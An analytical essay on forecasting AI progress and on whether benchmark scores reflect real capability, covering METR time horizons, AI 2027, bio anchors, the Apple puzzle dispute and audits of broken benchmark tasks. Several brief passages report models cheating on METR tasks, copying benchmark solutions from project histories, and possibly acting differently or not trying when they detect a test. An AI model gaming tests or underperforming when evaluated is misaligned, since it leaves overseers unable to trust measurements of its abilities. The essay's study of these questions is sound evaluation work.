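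METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the leading models with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but it can fit the whole series well even if the growth rate has recently changed. METR revised its task set in January 2026 and calculated the doubling time for different periods. The last two columns of the table extend each revised rate from METR's revised estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. They count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

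| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | One-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 | April 2032 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 | February 2030 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 | October 2028 |

Someone who assumes steady exponential growth still has to choose when the current trend began, and this choice moves the ten-year horizon by three and a half years. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the revised set of tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend since 2023 became steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

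One plausible cause of a faster rate since 2024 is that companies began training models that year to reason and to carry out long tasks. The faster growth could also be temporary. Companies at first spent little on this kind of training, so they could increase the spending very quickly, but once it makes up a large share of their budgets, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. METR's own researchers suggested that the faster growth might come from easy gains that would run out.

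In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the two rates to predict the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She was unsure whether the faster rate applied, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, even though the confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

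METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more evidence, using confidential data from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main result, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this figure very uncertain.

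In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

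In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam then compares benchmark trends with records of real work inside AI companies. After he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. A constant gap of that size would delay an exponential trend by only about five doublings, but Naam says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If he is right, the benchmark trend and the trend in real work have different shapes.

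Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. Asking whether progress has accelerated requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. For example, according to Naam, an increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The same models can therefore improve linearly on the index and exponentially in time horizon. Forecasters can still extrapolate either measure, but they shouldn't treat the shape of its graph as the shape of progress in general.

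### Growth that speeds up

The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures group published in April 2025. It came with a model of when AI would do the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

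A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out what that curve implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The infinite series of doubling times adds up to T₀/α. The model's central values were 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for α, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The next table compares three assumptions about later doublings, using the same starting values, including an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

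| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 65 | 168 |
| as long as the last | 42 | 73 |
| 10% less time than the last | 28 | 37 |

The starting point hardly matters on the superexponential curve. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay reaching a ten-year horizon by only about eight months, compared with more than 13 years under steady doubling. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, the most likely date for the automated coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model also used the same 10% in every run, so it did not account for uncertainty about that figure.

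The model stops using the curve once the horizon passes a threshold, so an infinite horizon does not by itself refute the curve. The authors expected acceleration partly because they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also noted that an AI better than people at tasks of every length might have no finite horizon, though they were unsure how relevant this was to the next few years. titotal replied that long tasks might be especially hard for AI because it has fewer examples of them to learn from. Neither side had measured how much skill each doubling requires.

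The model's second source of acceleration was its assumption that better AI would speed up AI research. This applied to all its curves, so even the one labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the assumption backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since given some support to the idea that AI speeds up its own development, but not to the separate claim that longer horizons become easier to double.

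titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. Both matched it closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, disagreed with titotal about method but accepted several of the criticisms. He agreed to drop a weak argument for acceleration and acknowledged that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's output. In June 2025 he released a version that treats the rate of acceleration as uncertain. The group has since revised its forecasts again, but its later model still has a parameter for acceleration, and the predicted dates still depend heavily on it. The group also still relies on METR's data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's time-horizon benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable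 AIs".

### Biological anchors

An older forecast shows how much a single growth rate can matter. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI that would transform the world. She based the amount required on several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computation done by a human brain. She then projected how quickly spending would grow, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Together, these three trends determine the growth in "effective compute". Her median date was in the early 2050s.

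Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thinks she was right that AI would improve fairly smoothly, mainly through more computing power. Her figures for spending and computing prices were close to the actual ones. Her anchors attracted most of the mockery, especially one based on all the computation in the history of animal evolution, but they made little difference to the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

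Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate Alexander uses is 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 model had become an easy task. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

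Together, Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with a later estimate of 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant 3.6-fold growth, that would take about 22 years. Correcting only the algorithmic figure reduces this to 13 years, and correcting all the figures reduces it to 12. A reviewer made a more detailed calculation by putting the later figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's. This moved the model's forecast from 2043 to 2030.

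Alexander says that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether that date is accurate. Researchers can check the growth rates against what has happened since 2020, but not yet the amount of computing power AGI requires.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that biological comparisons couldn't be used to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and that some new approach would probably make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared so far, since even reasoning models were a modest departure from earlier methods. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra expected if either existing methods worked quickly or researchers found better ones. Alexander thinks this was basically right, although he credits the rapid progress of existing methods rather than a new approach.

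Other critics came closer to the actual mistake. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, mainly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn predicted faster algorithmic progress and said the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

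A commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's result, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed, which left her little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that in 2022, when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she had more choices than Alexander allowed, but not that social pressure guided them.

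### When a data point is an outlier

Each curve implies a different value for the next model, so whether a result is surprising depends on the curve. METR reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. This was unremarkable on a steady exponential. In the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter called it strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential line, which showed 4 hours by the end of the year, and could not see how any model would get there in time. No model did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026 in Naam's version of METR's chart, which made the miss look like a delay of a few months rather than a refutation.

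How surprising a result is also depends on the measurement error. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of roughly five hours. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 89 days predicts 9 hours. METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval that included both predictions. If the lower half of that interval is treated as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is only about twice as probable under the faster rate as under the slower one, but more than 50 times as probable under either rate as under the single S-curve, which has a ceiling of a little over three hours.

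This rough calculation ignores differences between models released at the same time, and including them would weaken the evidence. Even so, someone who began at even odds between the two exponential rates should end at about 2 to 1 for the faster one, while someone who began at 10 to 1 for the slower rate should still favour it by more than 4 to 1. Cotra's large revision therefore makes most sense for someone who already took the faster rate seriously or had other evidence for it.

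Later AI models should make it easier to tell which curve fits better, because the forecasts move further apart, but those models have also been harder to measure. In June 2026, just before the two-part S-curve was due to diverge from METR's exponential, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

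## What a success or a failure on a test is taken to show

METR had difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol because what a model does on a test can differ from what it is able to do. Testers often cannot tell how accurately a score reflects ability, so they rely on a default assumption.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists call what someone does on a test their performance, and the ability behind it their competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) show that performance may not match competence, using the examples of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. For AI systems, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, which avoids having to decide whether a machine can know anything.

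Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is already assuming something about what capability is, and they offer an "Evaluation Card" for writing such assumptions down. Most AI evaluations borrow their assumptions from the oldest theory in educational testing, in which a score is a true score plus random error. Random errors cancel out over enough questions, but a model's score also shifts systematically with the wording of the questions, the settings and the surrounding text, and adding questions doesn't remove those shifts. If an awkward answer format lowers a model's score by 20 points on 50 questions, it will lower it by about 20 points on 1,000.

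### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the proposal that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds at it under some set of background conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. Reliability matters because even a program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a correct proof.

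The problem with this proposal is that a model can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. In one example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

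Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call directing output at the task "trying", without implying that the model has a will. To test for it, an evaluator changes the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails the first check.

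The test has acknowledged limits. It is hard to say how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one, and no behavioural test can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and fail without trying to succeed.

Under this definition, a success that survives both kinds of change is strong evidence of a capability, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. A failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because it rules out only the conditions that testers tried. The definition does not specify how long they should look for better conditions, and they usually decide when to stop based on their default assumptions.

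For some purposes, the general capability does not matter. Kevin could work for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised. A model that can write dangerous instructions still has that ability when a perfect content filter blocks them, but the product as a whole does not.

### Four readings in two pairs

A score can be taken at face value or explained away, which gives four readings.

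| Result | At face value | Explained away |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The model has the ability | It memorised the answers or used a shortcut |
| Low score | The model lacks the ability | The elicitation was poor or the test was unfair |

A wrong answer key can also produce a success or a failure. People tend to interpret test results in one of two ways. Under the deflationary default, they explain away successes and take failures at face value. The charitable default is the reverse. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers studying language models distinguish competence from performance almost exclusively when a model does well. This is an informed impression, since they have no count to support it.

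A reader can consistently give failures more weight than passes, or passes more weight than failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deflationary reader thinks a capable model would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an incapable one 60% of the time. For her, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1.5, and a failure divides them by 4. A charitable reader puts the pass rates at 40% and 10%, so for him a pass multiplies the odds by 4 and a failure divides them by only 1.5. If both start at even odds and the model passes one such test and fails another, she ends up 27% confident that the model is capable, and he ends up 73% confident. They disagree about how often each kind of model passes, which researchers can investigate.

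### The case for explaining away success

The argument for the deflationary default runs as follows.

1. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which contains many test questions and their answers.
2. A model can also do well by exploiting superficial patterns in the questions.
3. A model without the ability therefore has a good chance of a high score, so a high score is weak evidence.
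4. All of this pushes scores up, so a model that still fails probably lacks the ability.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They also cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google language model. BERT scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, but it relied largely on simple rules, such as answering yes whenever the two shared enough words, and its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

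The third premise depends on the size of the advantage, and the best way to measure that is to compare results on old and new questions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though people had done better on the newer one. They suggested contamination as a possible reason. But each year's competition has only 30 questions, so a model that solves 70% of such questions on average would often score eight percentage points above or below that by chance.

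Epoch AI compared scores on FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had with scores on problems withheld from it, and found no statistically significant difference. The advantage from leaked answers can therefore account for most of a score, as with GPT-4's memorised questions, or be too small to detect, so it will often be wrong to assume a large one.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it overlooks everything that can push a score down.

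### The case for explaining away failure

Charitable readers of test results argue that a capable model has a good chance of failing, because testers try only a few sets of conditions, often ones designed for people, and changing the conditions alone can turn failure into success. They add that it is hard to succeed reliably on varied questions without the ability, whatever method the model uses.

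Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, their term for judging AI by human standards without good reason. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. One study they discuss asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, which tests whether they follow grammar without also requiring the separate skill of answering questions about it.

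Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people and machines can be compared fairly only under similar constraints. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

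In a few cases researchers have found the hidden competence by looking inside a network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. It developed a general method for adding but still failed the test for a while, because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered until further training removed them.

A model's settings can also greatly affect its results. Shojaee and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 puzzles of increasing size, first at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next word, and then with some randomness. In a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, its accuracy collapsed at 4 blocks at temperature zero, but not until 30 with randomness. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, randomness raised its success rate from around zero to 18.2%. Someone who had tested only at temperature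 zero would have underestimated the model badly on the block puzzle but only slightly on the Tower of Hanoi.

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if its method is general, even if unfamiliar, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. They are right, but BERT's method was also unlike a person's, and it broke down on new examples. An unfamiliar method is a good reason to test a model on new kinds of question before deciding whether it has the ability.

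They consider the objection that human cognition is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. They reply that human cognition is a sensible place to start looking, but that whether a model has a particular ability should remain an empirical question. If an ability is defined as something implemented in a brain, no experiment could find it in a computer.

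A more serious worry is that charitable readers can excuse any failure. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat people at letter analogies, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did much worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

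People also have to keep track of positions in a shuffled alphabet, so that skill may be part of the ability being tested. The excuse can at least be checked, because if counting is the obstacle, a model with a counting tool should do about as well on the shuffled alphabet as on the ordinary one. Lampinen tested his explanation this way when he gave models the examples they had lacked. An excuse that predicts no improvement under any conditions only repeats the charitable default.

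### Apple's puzzles

All four readings appeared in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which six Apple researchers published in June 2025. They used puzzles of adjustable size to avoid contamination and to control difficulty precisely.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
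| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary models did, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail with eight disks, which take 255.

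Two other results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which models collapsed, the models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they had plenty left. Models also collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included a correct algorithm that they only had to follow. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers".

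Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which he credits to the model Claude Opus, that the tests were at fault. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong on puzzles that could not be solved. He also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, though the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

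For the Tower of Hanoi, he argued that the models had either reached their output limit or cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He then asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of moves would have taken about 330,000. He ran too few trials for firm statistics.

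### What the follow-up tests separated

The Apple team accepted part of this and, in a revised version, dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But the models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The output limit does not explain why the models' accuracy collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. His original analysis put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed, because it assumed that models write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning. He later dropped that assumption, acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models stopped before they had to.

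A model that stopped by choice should leave a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. Instead, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The error rate per move also apparently rose as the puzzle grew, so the failures don't look like occasional slips that become likely over a long list. If the rate were constant and half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, only about 58% would get through the 31 moves for five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly all of its five-disk attempts.

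One possible reason is that the models lost track of where the disks were. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the approach to nine puzzles, partly attributes the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to this. An earlier experiment by Su, Marques and colleagues, in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), counts against this as a full explanation. They let a language model make one move at a time and showed it the new position after each move, so it did not have to write a long list or remember the position. Its performance still collapsed with no more disks than before. At each size, the model seemed to settle into one pattern of moves, and it succeeded only when that pattern happened to be right.

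The drop in reasoning tokens has several possible interpretations, and a token count alone is not enough to choose between them. The Apple team saw a limit on how far reasoning models can scale their effort, while Lawsen saw a decision to be brief. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) says the drop suggests that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish.

Both positions also had weaknesses. Lawsen had to assume that the models left out moves they could have written, which fits poorly with the early errors and with Su and colleagues' result. He also took a correct program as a sign of understanding, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and the Apple team replied that the solution was probably in the training data. The Apple team had to assume that carrying out hundreds of steps without tools is a fair test of reasoning. They also had to explain why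 Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They thought River Crossing was probably rarer on the web, which implies that the point of collapse depends on familiarity as well as complexity.

The Apple team thus took the failed lists at face value and explained away the successful programs, while Lawsen did the reverse. Harding and Sharadin's test suggests a way to examine the programs. An evaluator could start the disks in an arbitrary legal arrangement spread over all three pegs, where the textbook program doesn't work, and ask the model for a program that does. A model that had only memorised the textbook program should fail.

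Both sides drew broader conclusions than the experiments support. These early-2025 models could not reliably carry out long procedures step by step, even when given the algorithm, and output length was not the main reason. The results do not show that the models were unable to devise a method.

### Can a test score count against scaling?

Many people expect failures like these to disappear as developers train models with more computing power. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two versions of this expectation. The weak scaling hypothesis concerns only a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data that its developers kept out of training. It says that loss L falls with computing power C according to a power law,

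L = a × Cᵏ

where a and k are constants. Measured values of k range from about −0.07 to −0.35, depending on the task, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by between 15% and 55%. The hypothesis would be false if the loss stopped falling as developers added computing power.

According to the strong scaling hypothesis, new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as a model's loss falls. Its supporters reason that a model can predict text very well only if it has learned something about the processes that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this version more important but unfalsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

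The suddenness may also come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for the whole answer. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT models disappeared when they gave partial credit.

A low score on a test such as Apple's therefore counts against neither version. The weak version makes no claim about puzzles, and a supporter of the strong version can always say that the ability will appear in a larger model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reach their verdict on the strong version partly because they define it to include unpredictability, and a supporter could drop that part of the definition. She might predict that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as Claude 3.7 Sonnet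 will write out the moves for eight disks correctly in 90% of attempts. A low score would then count against her, provided she had agreed beforehand on the prompt, the settings and the number of attempts. Someone who says that no amount of scaling will produce real reasoning must likewise name in advance a success that he would not attribute to the training data.

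## When the measuring instrument is at fault

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score also assumes that any model that deserves the score will get it. People who read benchmark results usually assume the same, so when a model fails a task, they blame the model rather than the task. In 2026, auditors checked this assumption on three widely used benchmarks and found faults in roughly 16%, 30% and 42% of their tasks, respectively.

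### Coding tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it isn't given. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

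By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, were so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

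In 49 of them, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem report never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things the report did not mention. One report described a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed two others at the same time, and the tests covered all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

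OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

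The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. But their count has some independent support. In the LessWrong thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a contributor who audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as posed. OpenAI's count also includes tasks whose main fault was lax tests, which make a task easier. Without those tasks, its two figures are 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of the contributor's range.

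### Errors in FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June the institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

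According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. If so, the old version was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI held and on those it didn't predate the corrections, so errors may have affected that comparison too.

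### How a test produces a plateau

Broken tasks lower the maximum score on a benchmark. If 16.4% of the tasks are broken, as in SWE-bench Verified, and no model passes them, a model that solves every other task scores 83.6%.

| Sound tasks solved | Benchmark score | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% | 59% | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 66% |
| 97% | 81% | 87% |

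The last two rows roughly match the best scores at the start and end of the slow six months. On this assumption, the models' failure rate on sound tasks fell by more than two thirds while the score rose by only six points. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken the small rise for the top of an S-curve.

The table also shows why blaming the model becomes a worse default as models improve. Weak models fail many sound tasks, so most of their failures reflect their own limits. As models get stronger, they fail fewer sound tasks, until most of their remaining failures come from broken ones.

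Models do pass some broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem report did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's release notes. If a model that scored 80.9% had passed 31 broken tasks, it would have solved about 89% of the sound ones instead of 97%. Memorisation inflates the score, which partly offsets the points lost to broken tests.

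### Passes that nobody checked

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited because o3 kept failing them, and nobody audited the other 362. An audit of failures can find tests that reject correct repairs, but it will mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones, because a model passes those. Even if a benchmark had as many overly lax tests as overly strict ones, such an audit would find almost only the strict ones, and every correction would raise the models' scores.

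An AI company has an interest in finding this kind of fault, so, like the physicists Birge criticised, it may investigate disappointing scores and leave flattering ones alone. But OpenAI did publish evidence against its own models when it found that GPT-5.2, like models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce an original repair from memory.

On SWE-bench Pro, wrongly awarded passes can matter a great deal. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but the agents' review left only 531 tasks that were not broken. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 on the engineers' stricter count. Lax tests can explain up to 30 of these passes on the first count and 69 on the second. The model must have passed the rest despite strict or badly specified tests, perhaps by picking up clues from the surrounding code or because it had seen the original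 repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A benchmark can also overstate models' abilities even when every task in it is sound. As *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out, test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they tend to leave out the messier parts of real work. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges the problem and says that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Checking the tasks one at a time will not reveal the problem, because it comes from the tasks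 the designers left out.

### A prior inside METR's success curve

Assumptions can also enter through the calculation that turns passes and failures into a headline number. METR models the probability that an AI system completes a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until March 3, 2026, however, its program maximised a slightly different quantity:

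10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The second term penalizes steep slopes. It is mathematically equivalent to a bell-shaped prior for the slope β, centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that a system does equally well on ten-second and ten-hour tasks, which nobody at METR believed. METR called the penalty a mistake and removed it.

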